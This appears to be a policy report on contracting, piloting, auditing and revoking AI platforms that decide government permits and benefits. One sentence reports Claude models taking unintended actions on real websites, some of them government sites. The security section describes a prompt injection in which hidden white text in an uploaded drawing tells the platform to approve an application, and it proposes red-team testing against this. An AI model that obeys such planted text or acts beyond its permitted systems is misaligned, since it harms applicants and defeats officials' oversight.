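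Vendors can reasonably object to the strictest version, which would forbid any change without the ministry's consent, because they sometimes need to fix a security hole the same night. An integrator also can't keep a model running after its maker has switched it off for everyone. The contract could allow emergency changes on condition that the platform is limited to preparatory work until the changed version has passed the ministry's test. If the maker retires the model and no successor passes, officials take the function back.

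### Data and converted rules

Under the EU clauses, the state owns the data it provides and the data the vendor creates or collects for it. The vendor may use the data only to perform the contract, unless an annex allows more. Lawyers should read that annex first, because one line about "service improvement" could remove this limit.

Vought requires contracts to permanently ban vendors from using non-public government data to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. A vendor might argue that a model it uses only inside the company is neither publicly nor commercially available. The ban in GSA's March draft was broader and also covered using the data to guide the vendor's own sales or business decisions.

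For a permit office, the most valuable things to own may be the converted rules and the instructions, thresholds and test cases that make the platform apply the state's law. The March draft gave the government all customisations made for it. The final clause gives more protection to a vendor's existing products, including configurations and workflows that it develops for several customers. This is fair to a firm that has spent years building its software, but a vendor could turn the café owner's 1.5-metre rule into a "pavement module", sell it to four cities, and then claim it as a general product. The contract should therefore list by name what the state owns.

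Location clauses should cover access as well as storage. Keeping case files on disks in the capital protects them less if a support engineer abroad can open them. But a small state that has one data centre and bans all copies abroad could lose its registers in a fire or flood, so it may want an encrypted backup in another country, with the keys kept at home.

### Security

The EU template has another annex to fill in here, on protection against attacks, which mentions tampering with training data and inputs meant to cause mistakes. For instance, an applicant could upload a drawing with white text on a white background that tells the platform to approve the application. An official would see only the drawing. The ministry should have testers try such tricks before it accepts the platform and after each change of model.

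GSA's final clause gives the vendor up to 72 hours after discovery to report an incident that may affect government data, with daily updates until the problem is solved. The example state makes 7,200 decisions in three working days. A vendor might also argue that hidden text in a drawing affected a permit but no data. A government contract should therefore define an incident to include anything that could have changed a decision, and require a telephone call the same day.

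Vendors must keep the evidence for 90 days under the American clause. If citizens have six months to appeal, that is too short.

### Subcontractors

The firm that signs the contract often controls neither the model nor the machines it runs on. GSA's March draft made the signing firm responsible for every company that directly or indirectly provided the AI. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the government and uses a large AI maker's model on click-through terms it can't negotiate. Mondaq's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About To Start* (2026) notes that such a firm could be liable for a model maker's failings but have no realistic way to make the model maker comply.

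The final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. This is close to the position of Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, who had argued that obligations should follow the data, whoever created the model. That works for privacy but less well for errors, because a maker can determine how a model treats permit applications without seeing one. A ministry needs its own short agreement with the model maker, covering notice of changes, retirement dates and continued service if the integrator fails. The maker may refuse to sign one with a small state, which should find this out before choosing a bidder.

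### Vendors' own limits on use

Model makers publish rules on how customers may use their products, and these rules can conflict with what a government wants. Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over such a rule, and the dispute ended with President Trump's order to federal agencies. The Defense Department had insisted on using Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

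GSA's draft clause of March 2026 would have applied the same demand to every vendor. It gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and provided that the AI "must not refuse" a task because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Vendors wouldn't have had to retrain a model to comply, so the draft would have overridden a written policy or a filter, but perhaps not a refusal that the maker had trained into the model. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft pulled back from the broad licence after protests from industry. Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) reports that it kept a "no refusals" requirement.

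Governments have a serious argument for limiting a vendor's control over a deployed system. Voters can remove a minister but not a software company, which might change its policy in the middle of tax season. A state that relies on the system to issue permits can't have the vendor suddenly decide that casino permits are against its values.

The counterargument is that the government usually decides for itself what is lawful until a court disagrees, and a parliament with a large majority can quickly make almost anything lawful. A vendor's limits may then be one of the few remaining checks, though an unreliable one, since the vendor can drop them to win the contract.

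The vendor's usage policy will rarely conflict with the work of a permit office, but it might in policing or in software that searches benefit claims for fraud. The practical solution is to attach the version of the policy in force at signing to the contract, and to let later changes bind the state only if it agrees. GSA's general terms already work roughly this way. A supplier can't make material changes to its terms on its own, and if it thinks the government has broken them, it has to keep providing the service while it pursues its claim. When the model refuses a case, the platform should record the refusal and send the file to an official so that the applicant isn't left waiting.

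Since none of this binds the vendor's home government, the state also needs a second model or enough officials to do the work.

### Liability and its cap

If the platform wrongly refuses a licence, the shopkeeper may sue the state, and the contract determines how much of any compensation the state can recover from the vendor. The EU clauses make the vendor cover claims over intellectual property and data protection, but not claims over wrong decisions. They also make the state cover the vendor against similar claims arising from the state's own data. A ministry with poorly kept registers should consider that risk before signing.

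When the government ends a contract because of the vendor's failure, the final American clause caps the vendor's liability for the cost of shutting down its system at 25% of the affected order. If the example state applied the same percentage to wrong decisions, the cap on an annual order of $40 million would be $10 million. If 5% of the year's decisions were wrong and each mistake cost $500 to correct and compensate, the bill would be $15 million, of which the state would pay $5 million.

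A higher liability cap backed by insurance is worth more than unlimited liability. Removing the cap wouldn't necessarily help, because large vendors would raise their prices or stay away, while a firm with $2 million in the bank could accept unlimited liability knowing it could never pay a large claim.

The definition of loss matters as much as the size of the liability cap. Many software contracts exclude "indirect" losses, and a vendor could argue that compensation the state pays to a shopkeeper is an indirect loss. The contract should list the costs the state can recover, including staff time for redoing decisions. Fee reductions for poor service should not count toward the cap, because a year of small failures could otherwise use it up before a large one occurs.

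### Publication

Secrecy is often the default. In 2023, NHS England, which runs the health service in England, signed a seven-year contract worth up to £330 million with a group led by the American software firm Palantir. It released the text with most pages blacked out. El Salvador's law restricts access to documents about its agreement with Google.

Vendors have legitimate secrets, such as the details of their security, but "commercially sensitive" can describe almost any page. GSA's general terms limit such claims by treating neither the supplier's agreement nor the contract's price list as confidential, although freedom of information law governs the release of unit prices. The EU clauses let the ministry publish the conclusions of its audits and, as an option, the technical documentation.

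The best time to negotiate redactions is before signing, while the vendor still wants the contract. The ministry and the vendor can agree on a short list of passages to withhold, with a reason and an expiry date for each. If the contract takes effect only when the ministry publishes it, the vendor has a motive to finish the list quickly. The list should never include the delegation levels, the error limits or the cost of leaving the contract.

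### Step-in right

None of the EU or American texts contains a step-in right for AI. In older kinds of outsourcing, such as call centres, the state could take over the building, telephones and staff. With an AI platform, it can take over the integrator's software and accounts but not a closed model, which stays on its maker's machines.

A useful clause therefore has to bind the model maker and the cloud host too, committing them to keep serving the ministry directly for, say, six months at the same price. The ministry would hold its own administrator accounts and current operating instructions from the first day, so that it doesn't depend on a bankrupt or hostile firm for access. If the platform uses a model whose weights the state can download and run itself, the model maker's promise becomes unnecessary.

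The ministry will want the right to step in and run the platform whenever it sees fit. The vendor will want to limit that right to serious breaches, because officials might break the platform and then blame the vendor for the errors. They can settle this by listing the triggers, such as insolvency or two days without service, and by freeing the vendor from liability for whatever officials do while they are in charge. The right is useless if no official knows how to run the platform, so two or three officials should run it for a day each year, with the vendor's staff watching but not helping.

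### Termination for convenience

The right to end a contract without proving fault is most valuable when fault is hard to prove. In American federal contracts, the vendor can recover its costs and some profit when the government uses this right. GSA's June draft required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for fault. That is fair to vendors, but it gives a ministry another reason to want the right to terminate without proving fault.

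The right to leave a contract can be useless if the state would owe too much for using it. Suppose the example state wants to leave after two years, with $120 million of fees still to come. If it would owe half of that, it will probably stay. The vendor could reasonably ask for some payment if it spent $30 million on setting up the platform and planned to recover the money over five years, because $18 million would still be outstanding. The state could instead pay for the set-up separately at the start. It would then owe only the fees for the notice period and any documented closing costs when it left.

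The general terms that Koses updated also limit what the government owes under a contract funded in stages to the money already set aside, even if the government terminates the contract. The vendor must give warning before the work has used 85% of that money. If no more is added, the contracting officer ends the unfunded part. A parliament that approves the money each year can therefore stop the contract by withholding approval, though it still needs a separate law to end the delegation. Vendors will charge more for this uncertainty.

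Under the same terms, a licence can't renew automatically without the government's express consent. A pilot contract should likewise expire unless someone signs an extension. The contract and the enabling act also have to be consistent on what a vendor receives if parliament repeals the act.

### Exit plan

Vought advises agencies to start arranging data transfer as soon as they decide not to extend a contract, but by then the vendor has lost interest in helping. It is better to settle exit terms before the award, and Legal 500 reads GSA's later clause as calling for this.

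GSA's March draft described a good export, in which the files must be in open formats and include enough structure for another system to rebuild the records and the links between them. A list of every permit would be useless in practice if it didn't link each permit to the applicant's file.

Under the final clause, the vendor must permanently delete government data and custom-made components when the contract closes, including backups and any model it has tuned for the government, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. Deletion protects privacy, but it could also destroy evidence for pending appeals or the tuned model that the next vendor needs. The contract should delay deletion until the vendor has completed the export, another system has loaded it, and officials have checked a sample of old cases in that system.

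The contract should require the vendor to carry out the first three steps once during the pilot, at a fixed price. Otherwise the state won't find out how good the export is until it needs it.

### A sample error clause

The following clause is for licences in the example state. Licences account for a quarter of the platform's work (12,500 decisions a month) and a quarter of the vendor's fee.

1. Each month the Audit Office examines 1,000 licence decisions that it has drawn at random. A decision is wrong if the law and the file required a different outcome, amount or condition.
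2. If 17 or more are wrong, the Audit Office notifies the Ministry and the Vendor that day. Within four hours the Vendor stops the platform from issuing licence decisions. A dispute about the finding does not delay the suspension.
3. The Vendor notifies the Ministry within 24 hours of learning of any fault, its own or a subcontractor's, that could make licence decisions wrong. The Ministry may then suspend on the terms of paragraph 2.
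4. The Ministry pays no licence fee for the period of suspension. The Vendor keeps all records available without charge. If an independent expert finds that fewer than 17 decisions were wrong and that no fault existed, the Ministry pays the fee it withheld.
5. The suspension ends when a corrected version makes no more than 10 errors in 1,000 cases that the Vendor has not seen. If this does not happen within 60 days, the Ministry may end the licence part of the contract without compensation.

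The threshold of 17 errors allows for chance. A platform that errs in exactly 1% of cases will average 10 errors per monthly sample but exceed 10 in about four months out of ten, so suspending it at 11 would be unfair. It will reach 17 only about once in three years, whereas a platform that errs in 2% of cases will reach 17 in nearly four months out of five. Checking the sample takes two or three people, at 20 minutes a case.

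A vendor would prefer a clause like this: "The Vendor shall use reasonable efforts to maintain appropriate accuracy. If performance declines materially, the parties shall discuss corrective measures in good faith. The Ministry may suspend affected services where proportionate. Fees remain payable while the platform is available."

Suppose that under this version the error rate rises to 4%. The vendor can choose how to measure accuracy, perhaps by counting every correctly copied name and address as a success. It can then say that performance hasn't declined "materially", because nobody recorded the initial level. During three months of good-faith discussion, the service makes 1,500 wrong licence decisions. If the ministry then suspends the service, the vendor can still collect about $830,000 a month by arguing that the platform is switched on and therefore "available".

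Even the strict clause fails if the state has no one to take over the work. Handling a month's licences without the platform would take about 90 officials at an hour per decision. If the platform kept drafting decisions and officials spent 20 minutes checking each one, it would take 30. A ministry that has cut its licensing office to five people will find a reason not to suspend the platform, regardless of the Audit Office's count. The contract can't fix that, so before signing, the ministry has to decide how many officials to keep.

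## Running the pilot and detecting errors

An error limit in a contract is useful only if the ministry can count errors, and many governments can't do this yet. Between May 2024 and December 2025, the national audit offices of 12 countries compared how ready their governments were for AI. *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), from EUROSAI, the association of European audit offices, reports that many of these governments see gains in productivity but don't consistently build monitoring into their projects, and that their indicators mostly measure efficiency.

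A ministry can avoid this by running the pilot in stages. Before the pilot starts, the ministry should write down which results it needs before each new stage and what would make it stop the pilot.

| Stage | What the platform does | What the ministry must show before going on | What stops the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | The officials' error rate, and that the rule is lawful | Reviewers can't agree on what an error is |
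| Shadow running | Decides real cases without effect | Fewer errors than the officials make, including in small groups of applicants | An output reaches an applicant or a live register |
| Limited group | Prepares decisions in one office | Officials catch most planted errors, and can work without the platform | Too many errors in the monthly sample, or too many missed by officials |
| Extension by function | Takes on one new function at a time | The earlier stages again, for that function | The same, or an unexplained jump in refusals or debts |
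| Independent review | Carries on unchanged | Outsiders find similar error rates in a sample of their own | No published review by the deadline |

### Measuring the officials first

The ministry first has to find out how well its officials do the job without AI. It can't do this later, because officials who have worked with AI drafts for a year no longer decide cases the way they used to.

In the example state, a ministry could draw 3,000 finished decisions at random and remove the outcome from each file. Two experienced officials would then decide every case separately, and a third would settle any disagreements. If the original decision was wrong in 90 cases, the error rate in the sample is 3%, and the true rate for all decisions probably lies between 2.4% and 3.7%. At 20 minutes a file, the two officials need 2,000 hours in total, or 15 months of one person's work.

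The two reviewers will sometimes disagree. For the café owner's permit, one might measure the passage from the edge of the table and the other from the chair behind it. If they disagree in one case in ten, the rule is unclear, and the ministry should clarify it before using software to apply it.

The ministry should also record waiting times, staff hours, the number of refusals and the share of appeals that succeed. A sudden change in the last two can reveal an error that a small sample misses.

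### Shadow running

During shadow running, officials must not see the platform's decisions, and an agent that would normally change a register works on a copy.

Suppose the platform processes 10,000 cases and its decision differs from the officials' in 400. Reviewers examine those cases without knowing which decision came from the platform. They find that the platform was right in 240 cases, the officials in 140 and neither in 20.

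The platform looks better, but these figures leave out mistakes that it shares with the officials, such as errors it learned from their past decisions. The reviewers should also check a random 1,000 of the 9,600 cases where the two agreed. If four of those are wrong, there are probably about 40 shared mistakes, so the officials made about 300 errors and the platform about 200.

Even if the platform makes fewer errors than officials do, the ministry should break the errors down by group before using it on live cases. If officials make 300 errors and the platform makes 200, the officials' errors may affect all kinds of people while nearly all of the platform's could concern applicants with a foreign birth certificate. The test should also include the busiest season, since results from a quiet spring show little about how the platform will handle the August rush for school grants.

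A ministry needs a trial with users to learn what officials will do with the platform's drafts, because shadow running can't show this. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes an evaluation in Los Angeles that combined a randomized trial of a chatbot for caseworkers with a 14-week pilot in their real work. The chatbot made caseworkers more accurate in the trial, but during the pilot they tended to use it less over time. A ministry that ran only the trial might have expected savings it would not get.

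### What a clean sample proves

At a 1% error rate, the platform would make 6,000 wrong decisions a year. A random sample of 3,000 decisions with no errors would rule out a rate that high, but it wouldn't show that the platform makes no errors.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random decisions is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 decisions, this is 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or about 5%. If the ministry finds no errors in 3,000 decisions, it can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. But at 600,000 decisions a year, a 0.1% error rate means 600 wrong decisions. To lower that limit to 60, the ministry would need an error-free sample of about 30,000.

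The result is even less informative about rare cases. If the state decides 6,000 disability claims a year, a random sample of 3,000 decisions will include about 30 of those claims. Even if reviewers find no errors in those 30, the error rate could still be 9.5%, or 570 wrong disability decisions a year. The ministry should draw a separate sample for each function in which a mistake would do serious harm.

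The calculation is valid only if the sample is random, which it isn't if the vendor chooses the cases or leaves out those that the platform "could not process".

### What checking costs

An official could instead check every case. At ten minutes each, 600,000 cases would take 100,000 hours, the work of about 63 full-time staff at 1,600 hours each.

| What officials check | Cases a year | Full-time staff |
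|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 600,000 | 63 |
| Every proposed refusal, if 15% of cases lead to one | 90,000 | 9 or 10 |
| A random 3,000 decisions a month | 36,000 | 4 |

Four people can measure the error rate quite precisely, but they correct only the errors they find. At a 1% error rate, that would be 360 of the 6,000 errors made each year. Checking refusals protects applicants better, though it misses permits that the platform should have refused and grants that are too small. Combining the two would take 13 or 14 people and is probably the best choice for most small states.

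Software errors can be easier to trace than officials' mistakes because they are more likely to share a cause. If a platform refuses a permit because a register holds an old address, it has probably refused other people for the same reason. Staff who find one such refusal can search the logs for the rest, so the 360 errors in the sample may help them find thousands more.

### When officials sign off on mistakes

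Checking every case works only if the officials notice the errors. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 125 caseworkers who help people apply for food assistance at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 answered unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question.

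The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could control how many were wrong. The worst version of the chatbot was right 53% of the time and the best was always right. Experts who audit food assistance cases had verified the answers.

Caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly without suggestions, and 76% with suggestions from a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time. But wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy even on easy questions, which they answered best on their own. Accuracy on those questions fell by two-thirds when the suggestion was wrong.

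Caseworkers also rejected good advice. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right still scored only 65%, although they could have scored 100% by copying it. A ministry therefore has to count both the errors its reviewers miss and the correct drafts they spoil. If officials in the example state catch a third of the platform's 6,000 errors, 4,000 remain. If they also spoil one correct draft in 200, they add 2,970 errors. The state then ends up with 6,970 wrong decisions, compared with 6,000 without the review.

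The experiment is limited because the caseworkers advise applicants and don't decide claims, and only about half the questions resembled their daily work. More than a third of the caseworkers also failed an attention check. The researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers are often distracted at work too. The results were similar without them.

Other studies suggest that over-reliance depends on who does the checking. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found over-reliance and four that didn't. All four that didn't tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find over-reliance among such experts found much less of it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the American military academy, followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks an estimated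 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. So a ministry has some reason to expect experienced permit officers to catch more of the AI's errors than borrowed staff would.

The design of the review screen also affects whether officials correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when this took extra effort. A ministry creates the same problem if its officials can approve a refusal with one click but have to write three paragraphs to reverse it. Reversing a draft decision should therefore take no more work than accepting it.

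### Ben Green's critique of oversight rules

Many laws respond to the risks of government algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight these policies require. Second, because the policies look like protection, they help agencies justify using faulty algorithms. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

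According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green gave the Financial Times a more mundane reason, which is that overseers have many cases and little time.

Green wants to move oversight from individual officials to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

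This would be slow if it applied to every tool that sorts incoming mail, so a parliament might reserve it for decisions about people's rights. It also makes a pilot hard to start, because the agency needs evidence beforehand that oversight works but can only get that evidence by trying it. Officials can try it without affecting anyone by reviewing AI drafts for cases that are already finished.

A ministry can accept Green's critique and still keep human review, because applicants need someone who can listen to them and change the result. But it shouldn't count a reviewer's signature as a safeguard until it has measured which errors reviewers catch.

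The planted-error test suggested for phone-camera fines also works here. Each month, someone outside the office mixes 100 drafts with known mistakes into the normal work and removes them before any letter goes out. If officials catch fewer than 80, the ministry suspends the platform in that office. An office that normally catches 90% will almost never fail, while one that catches 70% will nearly always fail. Officials should know that the test exists and that it measures the office as a whole, because people who fear punishment may reject good drafts to be safe.

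### The first live cases

The first group of live cases should be small, and mistakes should be easy to undo. Permits for café tables in one district would be suitable, because an owner who is wrongly refused loses some trade but can receive the permit the following week. Emergency payments to families without food would be unsuitable, even if the rules are simple.

Within that group, the ministry can randomly assign applications to the platform or the usual process, as a court could with AI drafts. A change in the weather or the economy then affects both halves equally.

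The office should also work without the platform for two days, with staff told only on the first morning. If the resulting backlog takes a month to clear, the ministry has kept too few people and can't realistically use its own stop rule.

### One change at a time

Good performance on café permits doesn't show that a platform can handle pensions, so each new function needs its own baseline and period of shadow running. If a ministry adds pensions in the same month that it moves permits from preparation to supervised decisions, and complaints then double, it will struggle to tell which change caused the increase.

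The ministry can put several functions through baseline and shadow running together, and only the live starts need to be separate. At three months each, ten live starts take two and a half years. If the ministry instead tackled the ten functions one after another, and each needed nine months, it would finish after seven and a half years, well past the end of the example state's five-year contract. A vendor or minister who wants to go faster should explain which checks to leave out.

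### When to stop

A stop rule needs a number or an event that people can't argue about on the day. Besides the monthly error limit and the test with planted errors, a ministry could suspend a function when:

- refusals, debts or findings of fraud rise by half in a month, and no change in the law or in applications explains it
- the share of appeals that succeed is clearly higher than before the pilot
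- a court, a tribunal or the ministry's own lawyers conclude that the rule is unlawful
- the platform acts outside its permitted systems, even once and without harm
- logs are missing, or someone has changed the model without testing it

A suspension can be partial. If the platform makes too many errors, it can go back to preparing decisions for officials to make. But if the rule it applies may be unlawful, officials have to stop applying it too, because they would make the same mistake by hand.

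The person who orders the suspension should work outside the project team, because the team has its reputation at stake. A minister could have the power to overrule that person, but only by publishing the reasons. The ministry should also write to everyone who may have received a wrong decision, since many won't know they have grounds to complain.

### Three failures

Governments have had to learn some of this from automated systems that are much simpler than today's AI.

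| | Robodebt (Australia) | MiDAS (Michigan) | Childcare benefits (Netherlands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule or model | Spread a year's income evenly over the year | Treated mismatched records and missing replies as fraud | Demanded full repayment for small failings; a model chose whom to check |
| People affected | About 433,000 | About 44,000 false findings of fraud | More than 40,000 parents |
| Early warning | Legal advice in 2014 | A fivefold rise in suspected fraud | A legal memo and an ombudsman's report in 2017 |
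| Main practice ended | November 2019 | August 2015 | October 2019 |

Robodebt was a scheme to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly earned too much to receive them. Australians on benefits reported their income every two weeks, but the tax office had only annual figures. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would be treated as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, when they had earned nothing. People had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years before.

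Lawyers in the responsible department had advised in late 2014 that the law didn't allow it to use averaged income to prove a debt. The government went ahead, and the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, but it continued the practice until it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court, nearly five years after the lawyers' advice. Refunds began in 2020. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

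MiDAS was the computer system of Michigan's unemployment insurance agency. From October 2013 it compared people's claims with their employers' records and sent a questionnaire when the two didn't match. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using once they found work. The system treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud, and the penalty could be four times the disputed benefit. The agency collected the money from wages and tax refunds.

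The agency ended fully automatic findings after 22 months. By then, some of the accused had sued. The agency took two more years to finish reviewing old cases, and found that 85% of the 40,195 automatic findings were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed, but human involvement wasn't enough to protect people from wrong findings.

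The Dutch tax authority required parents who claimed childcare benefit to prove they had paid their full share of the costs. If they couldn't account for a few hundred euros, it could reclaim the whole year's benefit, often more than €10,000. From 2013 it also used a model trained on earlier cases to pick applications for closer checks, and not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's risk score. The officials who did the checks couldn't see why the model had picked an application.

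In 2017 one of the authority's lawyers wrote that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, and the national ombudsman criticized the authority's treatment of the same group in a report. The country's highest administrative court had accepted the strict repayment rule for years and changed its position only in October 2019. The authority stopped using the risk model in 2020, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Compensation has taken years longer.

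### Faults in the policy and faults in the software

Robodebt's software correctly followed its instructions, dividing annual income by 26 to estimate what people earned each fortnight. A modern AI model with the same instructions would have sent the same letters. The faults were in the policy, which falsely assumed that people earned income evenly over the year and made them disprove their debts. An auditor who had tested the system against the department's own rule would have found an error rate close to zero, so a reviewer has to compare decisions with the law and the facts.

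In the Netherlands, officials demanded ruinous repayments because they read the law strictly, and they would have done so without any computer. The model's design was at fault for using nationality as a risk factor and for the lack of explanations, and these faults determined who suffered most. MiDAS had both a policy fault, treating silence as fraud, and a design fault, sending notices to abandoned accounts.

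A ministry can look for policy faults during the baseline stage, before it has bought anything. It could apply the planned rule by hand to 200 old cases where it knows the full facts. With Robodebt, that would have meant comparing averaged income with real payslips, and a few dozen cases of people with irregular work would have been enough to show the problem.

A jump in the number of cases is harder to use as a warning sign. Robodebt was meant to produce more cases, so the department could easily have explained the jump away. Someone who doesn't depend on the expected savings should judge whether such an explanation is adequate.

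### Who did it: attributing an agent's acts

Ordinary software follows steps that someone wrote down. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) explains that with agentic AI, a person sets the goal and the boundaries but doesn't direct each step. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that during evaluations and internal use, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. A government needs to be able to trace such an action to a particular agent, and then to a person.

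Estonia has tried to solve a version of this problem. In June 2026 the office of Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced "AI ID codes" that would let AI agents act for people and companies within clear limits, according to Biometric Update's *Estonia’s AI agent ID plan raises new questions about digital identity*. Some headlines overstated the plan as giving bots legal rights.

The plan has since become more modest. Anni Lehari leads Aruait, a €1 million state project on AI agents that runs until the end of 2028. Lehari says in ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes* that agents won't receive personal identification codes, and describes the announcement as a communications tactic. The aim is to link each agent to the person it acts for. If an agent obtains a building permit and problems follow, that person is still responsible.

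In October the economy ministry had a bill ready that would let people register a second code, called an "agent code", for software that acts on their behalf. Registration would be voluntary and at first open only to private individuals, with one agent each. *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved the bill on November 12 as an amendment to the Public Information Act. The bill then needed parliament's approval.

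People who want an agent to deal with the state today have to hand over their login and PIN, as the lawyer Peeter Mõtsküla explains in *AI agents need collars, not passports*. The agent can then do everything its owner can, and the public body can't tell the two apart. Mõtsküla thinks that an identity code is the wrong remedy because it distracts from what the agent may do and who answers for it, and that a narrow permission the owner can withdraw would settle both. In *Built for Delegation*, Luukas Ilves (2026) defends the plan on similar grounds, as an extension of Estonia's existing system for acting on someone else's behalf.

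The bill's critics accept the goal but doubt that a code achieves much by itself. Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state, sent the ministry 11 pages of objections and called the draft dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, points out in ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* that an agent also needs a way to prove its identity as securely as an ID card does. The minister, Liina Vahtras, replies that changing the law first will prevent delays later, and that an unused option harms nobody. Her point about harm is fair, but Estonia's technology industry association still found it unclear who would be responsible for what, and a law is the natural place to settle that.

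Estonia's bill covers agents that work for citizens, but a ministry has the same problem with its own platform. If the platform uses an official's login to refuse the café owner's permit, the register will show that the official refused it, even if the official was on holiday that day. Each agent therefore needs its own account, with access only to the systems it needs for its function, and staff must be able to switch it off without locking themselves out. The log should also record which agent acted and who last changed its instructions.

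Each person should be responsible for what they could have changed. An official who signs a refusal answers for that refusal. The head of the office answers for the platform's instructions and the number of files each official has to read, and the minister answers for the delegation level. Otherwise, as Green warns, the most junior person will take the blame for a workload that nobody could manage.

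An auditor can test all this in an afternoon by picking 50 of the platform's actions from the registers and asking the ministry to name the person responsible for each. If the ministry answers "the system" for several of them, it isn't ready for a higher delegation level.

### What audit offices can do

The last stage is a review by people who neither built nor bought the platform. In most countries the national audit office is the obvious candidate. It should choose its own cases, get the logs without going through the vendor, and publish the result before the ministry decides whether to extend the pilot. If the review isn't ready by the deadline, the pilot should end or pause. Otherwise a ministry that expects a bad result could keep the pilot running by delaying the review.

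Much of the audit work needs no AI expertise, though audit offices may doubt that they have the skills. An auditor who had compared ten Robodebt debts with the payslips could have found the flaw, and counting successful appeals needs only a spreadsheet. All 12 countries in the EUROSAI audit reported a shortage of AI experts, and governments compete with private firms for the few there are.

Costs may be harder to establish than errors. Fewer than half of the countries in the audit had a clearly defined AI budget, while others spread the spending across wider digital programmes. An auditor in the example state should count the vendor's $40 million plus the cost of all the people who check drafts, handle complaints and correct mistakes.

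If the audit office draws the monthly samples that can lead to the platform's suspension, it would be judging its own work in the final review. A small state could avoid this conflict of interest by asking another country's audit office to do that review and offering to do the same in return.

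## How a parliament authorises and revokes the arrangement

Only the ministry or parliament can end a pilot, even if an audit office shows that it has failed. Parliament has the most influence before the ministry signs the contract, when the state owes the vendor nothing. It can withdraw its permission later, usually by a simple majority, but the state may then owe the vendor money. Honduras has faced this risk since 2022, when its Congress repealed the law behind a set of privately governed zones and an American company claimed billions of dollars.

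### Before the ministry signs

An enabling act normally needs the same simple majority as any other law. If the constitution reserves the function for officials, parliament has to amend it first, which often takes two-thirds of the members.

The act should give the minister no power to promise that the delegation will last. In 1919 the High Court of Australia considered an agreement in which a minister would revoke some land's status as a public park and put it up for auction, and a claimant would give up its right to compensation in return. The court found the agreement invalid, partly because the law didn't authorise the minister to restrict future decisions in this way.

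Fewer parliaments vote on the contract itself. Honduras's constitution requires Congress to approve any contract whose effects extend into the next government's term, and other countries could copy that rule. Approval lets members read the price and exit terms while they can still change them. But it also helps the vendor, who can later argue that the state made the promise, not just one minister. A parliament that wants to read the contract without endorsing it could require the ministry to publish the text 30 days before it takes effect, and keep the right to reject it until then.

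The act can also require the ministry to report every six months on errors, appeals and how often officials override the platform. I'd add the amount the state would owe if it cancelled the contract on the day of the report, because members rarely learn this figure until they want to cancel. Ministries often send reports late, so the act could suspend the delegation automatically if a report is more than a month overdue.

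### After the ministry signs

The table gives typical rules, which vary between constitutions.

| Power | Vote it usually needs | Earliest effect | What stays in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing funds | A simple majority against the spending | The next budget | The enabling act, the contract and debts under it |
| Inquiry | A simple majority, or a quarter of the members in Germany | Months, for a report | Everything |
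| Repeal | A simple majority in each chamber, or often two-thirds for part of a constitution | Weeks to months | The contract and, usually, past decisions |
| Removing ministers | A majority of all members in France and Germany | 48 hours after the motion | The enabling act, the contract and the platform |

A parliament can fail to pass a budget and still pay the vendor. Spain's constitution, for example, automatically extends the previous year's budget until parliament approves a new one, so opponents of the platform would have to win a vote to remove its funding.

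The vendor may also have a valid claim to money that parliament has refused. In the early 1930s a new government in New South Wales refused to pay for newspaper advertising that its predecessor had ordered. Australia's High Court ruled in 1934 that a contract made in the ordinary course of government binds the state even if parliament hasn't yet voted the money, although the state can't pay until parliament does. The ministry can avoid this problem with a clause that limits its debt to money already voted, as American federal terms do for contracts funded in stages.

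In some countries, a minority of members can start a parliamentary inquiry. A quarter of the members of Germany's Bundestag can force one that the government opposes. The committee can then demand the contract and the logs. The inquiry does not itself change the arrangement, but its findings may persuade other members to vote for repeal.

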